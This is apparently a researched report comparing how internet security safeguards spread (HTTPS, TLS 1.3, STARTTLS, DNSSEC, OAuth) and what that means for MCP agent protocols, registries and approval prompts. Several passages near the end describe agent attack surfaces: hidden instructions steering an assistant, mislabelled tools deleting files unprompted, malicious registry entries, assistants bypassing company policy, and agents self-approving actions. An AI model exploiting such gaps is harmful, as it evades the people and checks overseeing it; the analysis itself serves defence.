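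Browser makers also reserved new features for secure pages, such as service workers, which let a site keep working offline. Felt and colleagues credit these features, along with public demand, for much of the growth among top sites. They describe the advantage Google's search ranking gave secure pages as very light. Both assessments are expert judgements, not measurements, and most of the experts worked for Google or Mozilla. Kerschbaumer and colleagues, writing eight years later with much more data, list largely the same causes and don't try to say which mattered most.

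### HTTP/2, where encryption was optional on paper

Browser makers also had a new version of the web's protocol to offer, HTTP/2, which can load pages faster because it carries many requests at once over a single connection. It grew out of Google's SPDY protocol, which ran over TLS.

In November 2013, a week after IETF engineers had discussed mass surveillance at a meeting in Vancouver, the working group's chair, Mark Nottingham, put three options to its mailing list:

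- Encrypt ordinary `http://` addresses whenever the server could, without checking the server's identity.
- Do the same, but check its identity.
- On the open web, use HTTP/2 only for `https://` addresses and leave everything else on the old version.

He thought the third option had the most support, including among browser makers. Its supporters wanted to make mass surveillance harder and to avoid problems with network equipment. Some equipment mishandled unfamiliar traffic on unencrypted connections but usually let encrypted traffic through because it couldn't read it. The first option would have hidden traffic from a passive eavesdropper, but an attacker who could alter the connection could have impersonated the server. Some participants also feared that the first option would give sites an excuse to put off proper HTTPS.

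Opponents pointed to the cost of certificates, since free ones from Let's Encrypt were still two years away. Schools, companies and mobile networks used filters and shared caches that had to read the traffic. Printers and home routers had no practical way to get a certificate. Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote the caching program Varnish, argued in early 2015 that much of the web needs no secrecy. His examples included local governments, which would have to use computing power for encryption just when thousands of people were looking for information about a flood.

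The group found no consensus for requiring encryption. RFC 7540, published in May 2015, defines HTTP/2 both with and without TLS. Software that uses TLS must use version 1.2 or later, and either side may treat the choice of a weak cipher as an error. Thomson and Schinazi later praised this cipher rule.

The makers of Firefox and Chrome had said they would support HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, and the other major browsers did the same. A site owner who wanted HTTP/2's speed therefore needed a certificate, even though the standard also allowed unencrypted connections. Unencrypted HTTP/2 is used mainly between programs inside data centres, where one company controls both ends.

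This refusal carried very little risk for the browser makers, because they required encryption only for the newer version of HTTP and left existing access unchanged. If a site had no certificate, the browser used the older version and the page still loaded, so users had no reason to switch to a more lenient browser. None of the studies shows how many sites adopted HTTPS to get the newer version.

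### Protocols without a weak option

QUIC, which the IETF standardised in 2021, went further and made encryption mandatory by including TLS 1.3 in its opening exchange. The newest version of HTTP runs over QUIC instead of TCP, the older protocol that delivers web traffic in order.

QUIC also hides most of the control information that TCP leaves visible. Network operators objected because they used that information to find the causes of delays. The working group compromised on a single visible bit that lets an observer estimate the delay, but either end may disable it. Operators can still block QUIC, and the browser then falls back to an older version of HTTP, usually with TLS.

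The QUIC group could require encryption, which the HTTP/2 group had not done, partly because QUIC was a new transport and nobody was already running an unencrypted standard version. Encryption also helped the designers, because makers of network equipment can't come to depend on a field their equipment can't read. The designers can therefore change that field later.

TLS 1.3, published in August 2018 as RFC 8446, removed weak options from a protocol already in use. The IETF had advised against old ciphers for years, but many administrators left them on. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some connections onto ciphers weakened to satisfy 1990s export rules. A TLS 1.3 connection cannot use those ciphers.

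The most disputed removal was the older RSA key exchange, in which the server's long-term key protected the secret for each connection. Anyone who later obtained that key could decrypt all the traffic they had recorded. In TLS 1.3's usual exchange, the two sides generate temporary keys for each connection and then discard them, so a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy.

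Banks and other large companies had deliberately used the old weakness by giving copies of their servers' keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted internal traffic to look for fraud, malware and faults. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology division of a US financial industry group, asked the working group to keep the option. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied with a plain no and added that the group had removed the option about a dozen drafts earlier.

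Two later proposals to restore inspection failed to win consensus. The first would have had the server reuse a fixed key that the server's owner could share, and the second required the client's agreement. Supporters warned that companies would otherwise stay on TLS 1.2 or place intrusive devices in the middle of every connection. Opponents replied that a mechanism built for a bank's data centre would work just as well for a government, and that companies could record what they needed at their own servers.

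ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, then published its own variant, eTLS, in October 2018. In eTLS, the server keeps a fixed key and shares it with the monitoring devices. An ordinary TLS 1.3 client can connect to such a server, so a bank's customer could lose forward secrecy without noticing. After the IETF objected to the name, ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. Companies could therefore still inspect traffic after the IETF took the option out of TLS, but they had to add the option themselves and could no longer call the result TLS.

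### When Chrome changed its default

Browser makers first made stricter rules optional. Since 2020, Firefox has had a mode that asks before opening any unencrypted page, but fewer than 1% of its users turn it on, according to Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025). Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that about two million people had ever enabled it, and that around a third of them later switched it off.

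In March 2025 Mozilla gave all Firefox users a milder version. The browser tries HTTPS first and silently returns to HTTP if that fails. This protects people from someone who only listens to the connection, but not from an attacker who can interfere with it and make the HTTPS attempt fail.

Google decided that Chrome would ask users for permission before their first visit to a public site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues announced in October 2025 that this would become the default a year later, and DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed on 21 October 2026 that the change had reached all users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome doesn't ask again unless the user has stayed away from the site for at least two weeks. Local addresses are exempt because nobody can get a publicly trusted certificate for a home router's address. Google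 says Chrome is the first browser to ask by default.

The change was feasible because so few unencrypted sites were left. Early data showed that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Google had also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many could switch without much difficulty but hadn't got round to it. In 2015 the same rule would have covered more than half of all page loads, and people would probably have learned to click through the warnings without reading them.

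Nearly every site now depends on certificates, so Google can also set terms for how authorities issue them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), posted on 3 December, announced that Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys of one common type from 15 March 2027, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Site owners whose certificates depend on such a key have just over three months to replace them before visitors see a full-page warning.

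### What agent protocols share with the web

Caller authentication in MCP started out much as HTTPS did. It is optional and hard to set up, and people other than the server's author bear much of the harm when it is missing. The web's history suggests making setup easier first. More server authors would probably use authentication if a hosting platform set it up for them, as Cloudflare did with certificates, than if they saw a warning about open servers.

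A login is harder to automate than encryption. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm who controls a domain, and the same kind of certificate works for any site. The developer of a file server also has to decide who may read files and who may delete them, which no outside service can determine. Some servers, such as one that publishes bus timetables, benefit from encryption but don't need a login, so a host that warned about every open MCP server would often do so needlessly.

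Agent protocols also lack the web's small group of dominant clients. A few companies made the browsers that nearly everyone used, and their engineers met in the same working groups. When they all refused to support unencrypted HTTP/2, site owners had to use encryption to serve HTTP/2 to browsers. Anyone can build an MCP client with an SDK, so a server developer who objects to one host's conditions may find plenty of other clients that will connect.

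MCP hosts could still copy what browser makers did with HTTP/2 and require a login only for servers that use an attractive new feature. Existing servers would keep working. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest something similar for the remaining unencrypted sites, with browsers continuing to open old ones but blocking any created after a fixed date. They admit that browsers can't reliably tell a site's age. An MCP host would have less trouble telling old servers from new ones, because client and server have to agree on a protocol version. Server developers could avoid the new rule by staying on an old version, so the feature would have to be one they wanted enough to upgrade.

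## When do optional security extensions succeed?

A host that required a login only for servers with a new feature would have to find out which servers support it. Protocols usually handle this by negotiation, in which each side announces its optional features, called extensions, and the two use the ones they share. Engineers have added many safeguards to the internet this way because it lets new software keep working with old. Some of these safeguards have spread, while others have stayed rare for decades.

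### How client and server agree

In July 2026, MCP gained a formal framework for extensions, which Alexander (2025) had set out in *Extensions*. The client lists its extensions in every request, and the server lists its own when a client asks what it can do. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, for example, lets the company's login system decide who may use which server. The employee's assistant and the file server can use it if both list it. If only one does, that side must fall back to the core protocol, or reject the request with an error if it treats the extension as mandatory.

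Falling back to a weaker mode keeps everyone connected, but it also lets whoever controls an announcement choose that mode by leaving out a line. Making two parties use a weaker mode when both support a stronger one is called a downgrade.

### A missing line between mail servers

Mail servers negotiate encryption through an extension called STARTTLS, which dates from 1999.

1. The sending server connects without encryption and asks which extensions the receiving server supports.
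2. The receiving server replies with a list that includes STARTTLS.
3. The sending server asks to start encryption, and the two set up a TLS connection.
4. The sending server transmits the message.

An attacker who controls the network between the two servers can delete STARTTLS from the list in step 2. The sending server then treats the other as unable to encrypt and sends the message in plain text. Neither server raises an alarm, because the altered reply looks just like one from an old server that never supported encryption. *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung, 2025) describes this attack as a consequence of adding encryption to email later, as an option.

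This attack has occurred in practice. DMARCguard recounts a 2015 study in which Durumeric and colleagues found that something on the network had corrupted the STARTTLS messages of 41,405 mail servers. In the worst case, 96% of the mail from Tunisia to Gmail travelled in plain text. Some of the interference probably came from company firewalls that blocked encryption to inspect mail, but this also left the messages readable to anyone else on the route.

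Encryption can also give little protection even when it is used. If the receiving server's certificate has expired or names the wrong server, the sending server can accept it anyway, send the mail in plain text or not send it. Most accept it, according to APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024), because the mail then arrives and someone who only listens can't read it. But these servers will also accept a certificate from an attacker who intercepts the connection.

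### A promise made in advance

Both repairs for STARTTLS let the receiving domain declare in advance that it always supports encryption. If the offer of encryption is then missing, the sending server treats this as an error. It holds the message, tries again later and, if the retries fail, returns it to the author.

With DANE, standardised for mail in 2015, the domain's owner publishes a fingerprint of the mail server's key in DNS. An attacker could normally delete that record as easily as he deletes STARTTLS, so DANE relies on DNSSEC, which signs DNS records. DNSSEC also lets a DNS server prove that a record doesn't exist, so a sending mail server can tell a deleted record from one that was never there.

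MTA-STS, published in 2018, does not require DNSSEC. The domain owner publishes a policy over HTTPS that lists the domain's mail servers, requires senders to check for a valid certificate, and specifies how long senders should remember the policy. An attacker who first appears during that period can't remove the protection by blocking access to the policy. However, an attacker who is already present when a sending server first looks for the policy can block it, so MTA-STS has a gap at first contact, much like SSH's.

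Few domains have adopted MTA-STS or DANE. URIports' *MTA-STS adoption* reports MTA-STS policies on 0.3% of the million most popular domains at the start of 2024, 0.5% a year later and 0.7% at the start of 2026. DMARCguard's scan in February 2026 put DANE at 0.0%. That figure probably understates its use, since some European hosting companies turn DANE on for all their customers, including many whose domains aren't on any list of popular sites.

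Ashiq and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft chose MTA-STS because it doesn't require DNSSEC. Personal Gmail addresses are therefore protected, but a business that uses Google's servers under its own domain has to publish its own policy. Many popular domains use Google or Microsoft for their mail. Both companies already have valid certificates, so the domain owners mainly need to publish a policy, but hardly any do. They see nothing go wrong without one, and they may lose mail if they make a mistake in it.

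### IPsec and DNSSEC

IPsec encrypts and authenticates individual internet packets, so in principle it can protect every program on a computer at once. The designers of IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, required every IPv6 device to include it. In December 2011, RFC 6434, by Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten, changed this requirement to a recommendation, from MUST to SHOULD. The RFC argued that some devices, such as small sensors, could not justify the full system, and that others might do better with security built into each application.

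The original rule made IPsec mandatory to implement but not to use. Two strangers' computers need a way to verify each other's keys before they can use IPsec, and no system for that ever covered the whole internet. A device without IPsec could still exchange traffic with all the others, so its maker got no complaints. Meanwhile, TLS and SSH protected the applications people cared about. IPsec did succeed in private networks between offices, where one company runs both ends and can distribute the keys itself.

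DNSSEC, by contrast, has always been optional, but it has fared little better. About 5% of domains used it in 2024, according to APNIC, and several large mail providers, including Gmail, did not support it. A domain's owner has to sign its records, but visitors benefit only if their DNS service checks the signatures. HTTPS also now serves much of DNSSEC's purpose on the web, since an impostor who redirects visitors to his own server still lacks a certificate for the domain.

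DNSSEC does make failures visible, but the risk falls on the domains that adopt it. If a domain's signature is faulty, users whose DNS service checks signatures can't reach it, whereas an unsigned domain works for everyone. When the messaging company Slack tried to sign its main domain in September 2021, some of its users couldn't reach it for up to a day. That gave any administrator who read about it a good reason not to adopt DNSSEC.

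Discounts from registries have helped adoption. The Dutch and Swedish registries gave discounts for signed domains, and hosting companies there signed their customers' domains in bulk to get the discount. By 2017, about half the names under .nl and .se were signed, compared with about 1% under .com. This fits the adoption model, in which a subsidy can make up for a small private benefit.

### How OAuth's options became rules

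Eran Hammer, the lead editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in July 2012 and took his name off the document. He complained that the working group, divided between web developers and enterprise software vendors, had settled too many disputes by leaving both options open. He considered the result less secure than OAuth 1.0. The standard came out that October as RFC 6749, which includes a warning that it is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations".

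Engineers spent the following years removing these options. For example, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which MCP's authorization flow uses, ties a login's temporary code to the client that asked for it by means of a hash. It began in 2015 as an extension for mobile apps, which can't keep a long-term secret. In January 2025, RFC 9700 required it for every client that can't keep such a secret and required authorization servers to support it. RFC 9700 also banned a method in which users typed their password into the client, and required exact matching of return addresses for most clients. Clients that deal with several authorization servers now have to defend against mix-up attacks. The OAuth 2.1 draft includes these protections in its main text and drops the unsafe methods, but MCP's July 2026 rules still cite it as a draft.

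PKCE itself had a downgrade problem. If an authorization server supports the hash but doesn't require it, an attacker can start a login that omits it. RFC 9700 therefore requires the server to refuse the exchange if the client later sends a secret but the login began without a hash.

OAuth's history gives some support to both Hammer and the working group. Developers adopted OAuth 2.0 almost everywhere, which they might not have done with a stricter version. But more than twelve years passed before the main security advice became firm, and software written in the meantime still runs. MCP could start from the stricter rules because it had no old clients to protect. Even so, most of the authorization servers that Zhou and colleagues tested failed to enforce the hash properly.

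### Four conditions

The cases differ in whether the first adopter benefited, whether anyone noticed when the safeguard was missing, whether software silently kept running without it, and whether anyone set a date for requiring it.

| Safeguard | Gain for an early adopter | Is its absence noticed? | Silent fallback? | Date for a requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARTTLS | Some, against eavesdroppers | No | Yes | None | Common, but easy to remove |
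| MTA-STS | Good, if senders check | No, until a domain has a policy | Not under an enforced policy | None | 0.7% of popular domains |
| DNSSEC | Small | No | Yes, for unsigned domains | None | About 5% of domains |
| IPsec in IPv6 | Only if one party runs both ends | No | Yes | In force from the start, then withdrawn | Mostly private networks |
| PKCE | Good for mobile apps | No, unless the server insists | Yes, unless the server insists | 2025, after ten years | Required for many clients |

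The best-supported condition for success is that early adopters benefit, since this also explains the spread of SSH and signed Dutch domains. A ban on silent fallback affects whether a safeguard works rather than whether people adopt it. STARTTLS spread because it falls back to unencrypted connections, but this also allows an attacker to defeat it. MTA-STS closes that gap but may deter cautious administrators. It is sensible to permit fallback while a safeguard spreads and then withdraw the fallback, as browser makers did with unencrypted pages.

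That sequence works only if someone sets a deadline and enforces it. IPsec was required from the beginning, but no one rejected devices that lacked it. Google and Yahoo set and enforced a deadline for DMARC, and adoption sped up. These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, so they are better used as a checklist than as a law.

### MCP's extensions are off by default

MCP's maintainers introduced extensions mainly for stability. They explained in their guide that developers could add capabilities without changing the core, leaving "room to experiment" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SDK makers don't have to support any extension, but any they do support must be off until a developer turns it on. Model Context Protocol's *Extensions*, part of the official Python SDK's documentation, repeats this off-by-default rule.

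Keeping extensions off by default is cautious for a new feature such as interactive charts, but permissive for a safeguard. SDK makers who think a security extension should be on for everybody can't turn it on by default without violating a MUST requirement. They would first have to persuade the maintainers to put the safeguard into the core protocol.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is the best test so far. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed it in June 2025, and it became stable a year later. When an employee logs in to her assistant, the assistant gets a signed statement of her identity from the company's login system. It exchanges that statement for a token for each server the administrator has allowed, and she never sees a separate approval page.

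Early adopters gain a lot from the extension. The Model Context Protocol project promoted it as a way to end repeated approval prompts as well as to enforce policy. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, one customer says that 2,000 employees now find their tools connected on their first day. Okta was the first login provider to support the extension, Anthropic and Microsoft added it to their clients, and seven server makers, including Atlassian and Figma, supported it by launch.

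Security extensions still have much less support than MCP Apps, the extension for interactive interfaces. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* listed 11 clients. All of them supported MCP Apps, one supported Enterprise-Managed Authorization, and none supported the extension for programs that log in without a user. Volunteers maintain the list, and it omits support that Anthropic and Microsoft had already announced, but correcting it would still leave a large difference. This may be because users notice missing interactive features sooner than missing security policies.

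The extension can protect the company only if the company's login provider, its assistants' makers and each server's operator support it, and InfoQ (2026) called the launch a partial step for that reason. An administrator then has to set the policy. Even so, if the file server also accepts ordinary logins, an employee can connect an unapproved assistant that lacks the extension and grant it access herself. To prevent this, the server has to refuse such assistants. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* expressly allows this, but the server's operator decides whether to do it.

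An assistant can trigger this fallback, and so avoid the company's policy, by leaving the extension off its own list. No attacker has to alter messages in transit, which HTTPS normally prevents. The extension also controls only which servers an assistant may reach. InfoQ cites Ehsan Hosseini's distinction between controlling connections and controlling individual actions. Deleting a document is an individual action, so the extension doesn't control it.

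Moving an extension into the core protocol would remove some of this freedom. The feature would apply from the revision that includes it onward, whether or not either side announces it. But a client could still declare an older revision, and many servers will accept one for years. In August 2026, Zuplo, which sells software for managing connections between programs, found that only 2 of the 22 clients and tools on its list supported the July revision. It advised server developers to keep accepting the older way of connecting. A safeguard can also be optional within the core protocol, as MCP's authorization rules are.

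### A timetable for removing features

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has set dates for dropping old features since it adopted a deprecation policy in July 2026. Under the policy, MCP names a replacement for a deprecated feature if one is needed, and keeps the feature for at least twelve months after the release that deprecates it. The makers of the best-supported SDKs must mark the feature as deprecated in their code and should make programs that use it print a warning, which would alert developers who never read the specification.

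The policy applies to Dynamic Client Registration, the automatic method that Zhou and colleagues found to be flawed on many of the servers they tested. The twelve-month period ends on 28 July 2027. The maintainers plan releases for 30 March and 28 September that year, so they could remove the method in September at the earliest.

They can shorten the wait to ninety days for an active security risk, but only if someone has published an advisory or documented attacks and the risk can't be fixed without removing the feature. Registration flaws have led to public advisories, but an operator can fix the most common flaw by restricting return addresses, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

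Model Context Protocol's core maintainers decide whether to remove a feature, and SDK makers may keep the code for a feature after it leaves the specification. As of the July revision, the protocol's list of removed features was empty.

The deprecation policy has no equivalent process for making an option mandatory, but the security engineer might be able to use deprecation for that. The policy covers rules of behaviour as well as messages, and it accepts a security risk as grounds for deprecation. She could propose deprecating the practice of running internet-facing servers without checking callers, with an exception for public information. Server authors would get a year's notice and a warning from their SDK.

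If the maintainers accepted her proposal in time for the March 2027 release, the year would end on 30 March 2028. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules that spring's release for the last Tuesday of March, the 28th. Unless the maintainers delayed it by two days, the new rule would wait until September 2028.

### When does the issuer name become a MUST?

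The check on the authorization server's name meets the first condition well. If a company's authorization server sends its name and employees' assistants check it, the employees' logins are safer at once, without any other company having to act. Sending the name takes little work. Duende Software (2026), which makes authorization server software, told customers to confirm that the setting was enabled and noted that it is on by default.

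The weak point is that a client may silently fall back to accepting replies that don't name the authorization server. An authorization server can announce in its public description that it always sends its name, and a client must then reject any reply without one. This resembles the advance promise in MTA-STS, but in a mix-up attack the assistant believes it is dealing with the malicious travel server's authorization server, so it reads a description that the attacker wrote and that omits the announcement.

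The company's own authorization server issues the code. If the server also sends its name, the assistant detects that the name doesn't match and stops. If the server doesn't send its name, the assistant finds no announcement and no name, so it continues and sends the code to the attacker.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) eases the changeover by having clients compare the issuer name even if the server never announced that it would send one. The IETF's standard recommends that clients discard such replies. But operators often start sending the name before they update their server's description, so discarding those replies would have broken legitimate logins.

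The planned change from SHOULD to MUST will therefore close the gap only if it applies to clients too. At present, whether a client rejects a reply that doesn't name its sender depends on what the server has announced. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, this will continue until a future revision sets out how to upgrade. The maintainers have said that clients will eventually have to reject all such replies. There is a precedent in MCP's November 2025 revision, which directs clients to stop if an authorization server doesn't list support for PKCE.

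The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) haven't set a date for requiring the name in authorization servers' replies. The draft on MCP's site at the end of October 2026 still used SHOULD. To get a MUST into the March release, someone would have to write the proposal and win five votes by mid-January. Makers of authorization servers would then have to add the name, operators would have to install the update, and developers of SDKs and hosts would have to reject replies that lack the name. MCP's maintainers control only the specification and the official SDKs, so announcing a date well ahead would be their main way to influence the other groups.

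### Trying a safeguard before requiring it

The argument for extensions is that voluntary adopters can find the faults in a safeguard before everyone has to use it. MCP's experience with Tasks, a feature for long-running work, supports this. The maintainers added Tasks to the core protocol as an experiment in November 2025. Production use exposed so many problems that they redesigned it and moved it into an extension, and everyone who had built on the first version had to migrate. A mandatory login scheme with similar faults would have done more damage.

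Since autumn 2026 the framework has also required evidence. A new extension normally starts as Experimental, moves to Beta, and then either becomes Stable or joins the core. During Beta its maintainers keep a public list of implementations and feedback. To become Stable it needs a test, plus a client and a server that work together and were built by different people. PKCE followed a similar path in OAuth, where years of optional use gave RFC 9700 good grounds for requiring it.

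A trial among volunteers can show that a safeguard works, but not that other people will adopt it, because volunteers have the most to gain. Optional features can also fragment. Arcade, which sells a gateway that handles such differences, gives the example of two clients with incompatible extensions for the same purpose, each in several versions. For safeguards, version differences matter most. If one side of a connection updates a Beta extension, a side that doesn't recognise the new version should leave the extension off. A routine update could therefore disable a protection without anyone noticing, unless one side refused to continue.

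A fixed end to the trial would address much of this. Each Beta extension already needs a declared goal of either becoming Stable or joining the core. For safeguards, the maintainers could also require a target release, which they could postpone if the trial went badly. They would have to postpone it publicly, and until they did, every developer would know when to be ready.

Another approach is to build the safeguard into an extension that people want anyway. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), MCP Apps sends every action a user takes in an interactive interface through the same consent and logging as an ordinary tool call, so clients that adopted it for the interfaces adopted that rule too. The maintainers' experimental extension for file transfers also includes a safeguard. In the design that Model Context Protocol described in November, the host gets the user's approval before it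 sends a file, and if no user is present, a policy decides whether to send it. A developer who wants uploads would also have to build the approval step.

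## Which companies can impose stricter defaults on agents now?

Google and Yahoo could set terms for bulk email senders because the senders needed to reach their users. A company becomes a gatekeeper like this when so many others must work with its product that its entry conditions act as rules. In agent software, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Windows come closest to being gatekeepers, and all three set conditions for MCP servers that go beyond what the protocol requires. Claude's directory alone listed over 950 servers in July 2026, and Anthropic says that millions of people use them every day.

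### What Claude's and ChatGPT's directories demand

A company that sells online storage and wants to list its file server in both directories would have to meet the conditions in Anthropic's checklist and policy and in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The table compares the main ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must give verified contact details | Must prove the identity of the person or business |
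| Tool labels | A title, and read-only or destructive | Must match what the tool does, with a written justification |
| Login | OAuth 2.0, if the server requires a login | OAuth details, if the developer chooses OAuth |
| Before listing | Automatic scan | Automated scans or manual review |
| After listing | Ongoing review | Periodic comparison with the published tool definitions |

MCP makes labels optional, but Anthropic requires them for servers listed in Claude's directory and has attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels. Anthropic also rejects tools that can both read and change data, so the storage company has to offer reading and deleting as separate tools. For listed servers, this rule removes the problem that Morrow tried to solve with SEP-1862. Claude can run tools labeled read-only without confirming each call, but it always asks before using one labeled destructive.

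Both companies are less demanding about logins. Anthropic requires OAuth only for remote servers that "require authentication", a conditional requirement much like MCP's own. Neither rule would by itself exclude a server that answers anyone. Open access makes sense for bus timetables, but since both companies already insist on accurate labels, they could also require logins on every server with a tool that changes data.

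The labels that authors give their tools also need checking, because a listing encourages the host to trust them. After scanning a server, Anthropic lists it as a "Community" connector by default. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for "Verified" status, and tools run the same way under either status. If an author marked a `delete_file` tool read-only and the scan missed the error, Claude could delete documents without asking.

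OpenAI regularly scans each listed server and compares its tool definitions with the published ones. If the developer removes a tool, it disappears from the listing at the next scan. New tools become available only after they pass automated checks, and users keep the old definition of a changed tool until the new one passes. But OpenAI stores only the definitions, while calls go to the developer's live server. A developer could therefore make an "archive" tool delete files without changing its description or label, and the scan would show no difference.

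Administrators get more control over servers that a company connects privately. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools an administrator approved. If the developer of an employee's file server adds `delete_file` a month later, the employee can't use it through ChatGPT until an administrator reviews the update. On Enterprise and Education plans, new actions stay off until an administrator enables them. This addresses the NSA's warning about trusted servers that gain new powers unnoticed.

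### What the official registry leaves to others

The MCP project runs a list of public servers, the MCP Registry, which is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP and is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers intend it mainly for marketplaces, which copy its entries and can add their own checks. The registry stores a server's name, description and location, but not its code.

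The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It leaves code scanning to package hosts and marketplaces. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says that maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and that users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

Even the ownership check had a permissive default in its error handling. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw that affected container images. If the site hosting an image rejected the Registry's lookup because of too many requests, the Registry accepted the entry without confirming who owned the image. For every other package type, a failed lookup blocked the entry.

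Leaving security checks to marketplaces works only if the marketplaces do them. During the research behind its April 2026 report, OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, those nine did no review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, which leaves the outcome at one registry unexplained. The test shows how easily an attacker could get a malicious server listed, but not how many people would have installed it or how soon someone would have removed it.

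A listing can also become dangerous after a registry accepts it. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examines six registries and describes how an attacker can take over a GitHub account name that a developer has given up. The attacker recreates the server under that name, and old listings lead to the attacker's code. Docker protects its catalog by tying each local server to one exact version of its source code. When the developer changes the code, an AI system reviews the update.

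### Isolation on Windows

Microsoft can limit what a server does on a user's machine as well as decide whether to list it. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) said that servers on Windows 11 would have to meet a security baseline, including a unique identity and signed code. DevClass' *MCP will be built into Windows to make an ‘agentic OS’* adds that Microsoft planned to test servers' interfaces and make developers declare the privileges their servers need.

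By November 2025 Microsoft had an on-device registry through which agents find servers. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a proxy that handles all traffic between agents and these servers. The proxy verifies the client, enforces permissions and logs every interaction, all of which MCP leaves largely to developers.

Servers reached through this registry run in isolation by default. According to Microsoft, a contained server has its own Windows session and user account and can use only approved resources. If hidden instructions cause the employee's assistant to misuse a local file server, the damage is limited to the folders that server is allowed to open.

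To run this way, a server must be an `.exe` program with a package identity, which Windows uses to recognise an installed application. Servers distributed as MCP bundles, a simpler format, don't meet these conditions, and Microsoft keeps them out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors".

The system is weaker because developers don't have to use the registry. Origin, a security company that analysed the system, noted that MCP servers could still run on Windows without being registered. An assistant that starts servers from its own configuration file can therefore bypass the proxy and isolation. Microsoft also still warns in its documentation that parts of the system may change before release.

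### What hosts do with an unlabelled tool

Because MCP treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous by default, a host's maker has three main options: ask the user, run the tool anyway, or run it in isolation.

| Host or mode | Unlabelled tool |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, developer mode | Asks, because it counts as a tool that changes data |
| Claude Code | Asks, as it does for other MCP tools |
| Codex CLI, "writes" mode | Asks every time |
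| Codex CLI, "auto" mode | Probably runs |
| Windows on-device registry | Runs the whole server in isolation |
| Auxilia | Runs |

The ChatGPT entry comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes from *Managing MCP permissions in Claude Code*, a guide by Spendesk, which makes spending-management software. Auxilia, a small platform for building agents, sets every tool to "Always allow" when someone first connects a server. In its documentation, Auxilia advises the agent's builder to tighten the settings before giving other people access.

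The evidence on Codex is less clear. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, lists unlabelled tools as running without approval in "auto" mode, but writes elsewhere in the article that Codex requires approval for them. OpenAI promises approval for tools labelled destructive, which leaves open whether unlabelled tools need it too. The "writes" mode, which OpenAI added in July 2026, runs tools labelled read-only and asks before running any others, but the user has to select it.

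Most hosts also let users turn approval off. In March 2026, Visual Studio Code added a menu of permission levels for its Copilot assistant. "Bypass Approvals" automatically approves tool calls, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). GitHub (2026) described "Autopilot" as letting agents approve their own actions and work until the task is complete. Users can also disable prompts in every project with a single setting, although Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says a warning appears the first time. In Claude, a user can choose "Allow all" for a whole server. For the server from Rentman, a vendor that documents this option, that covers 55 tools.

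Administrators can limit some of these choices. Anthropic lets an organisation mark each tool "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and individual users can't override the restriction. So the employee's company could let Claude read documents but block deletion for everyone.

Little public data exists on how many people turn approval off. The closest figure is that 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode. That is a stricter setting, so the figure doesn't show how many people remove a prompt that annoys them.

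### Prompts that people click through

A permission prompt protects the employee only if she reads it, and frequent prompts make that less likely. In its guide, Spendesk tells customers that one question may require several tool calls, each with its own permission prompt, and explains how to stop the prompts. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users complained that ChatGPT kept asking for permission to use tools they had labelled read-only. One called it "really tedious". These complaints don't show how often people approve something harmful.

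The prompts could also be more informative. According to a March 2026 Model Context Protocol post, no client showed a tool's labels in its approval dialog. A user could therefore see a tool's name but not whether its author considered it destructive. The post also described developers of autonomous agents as regarding confirmations as friction and preferring sandboxing.

Codex's "writes" mode prompts less often because it skips read-only tools, but it doesn't let the user approve a tool for the rest of the session. If the employee's assistant deletes 40 old drafts one at a time, she gets 40 prompts. By the thirtieth she may be clicking without looking, but if she could approve the tool once for the session, the later deletions would go through without her seeing them.

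Another approach is to have an AI model review the agent's requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer in Codex that is meant to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or causing serious irreversible damage. This spares the user most of the approval prompts, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a similar feature in VS Code can make mistakes.

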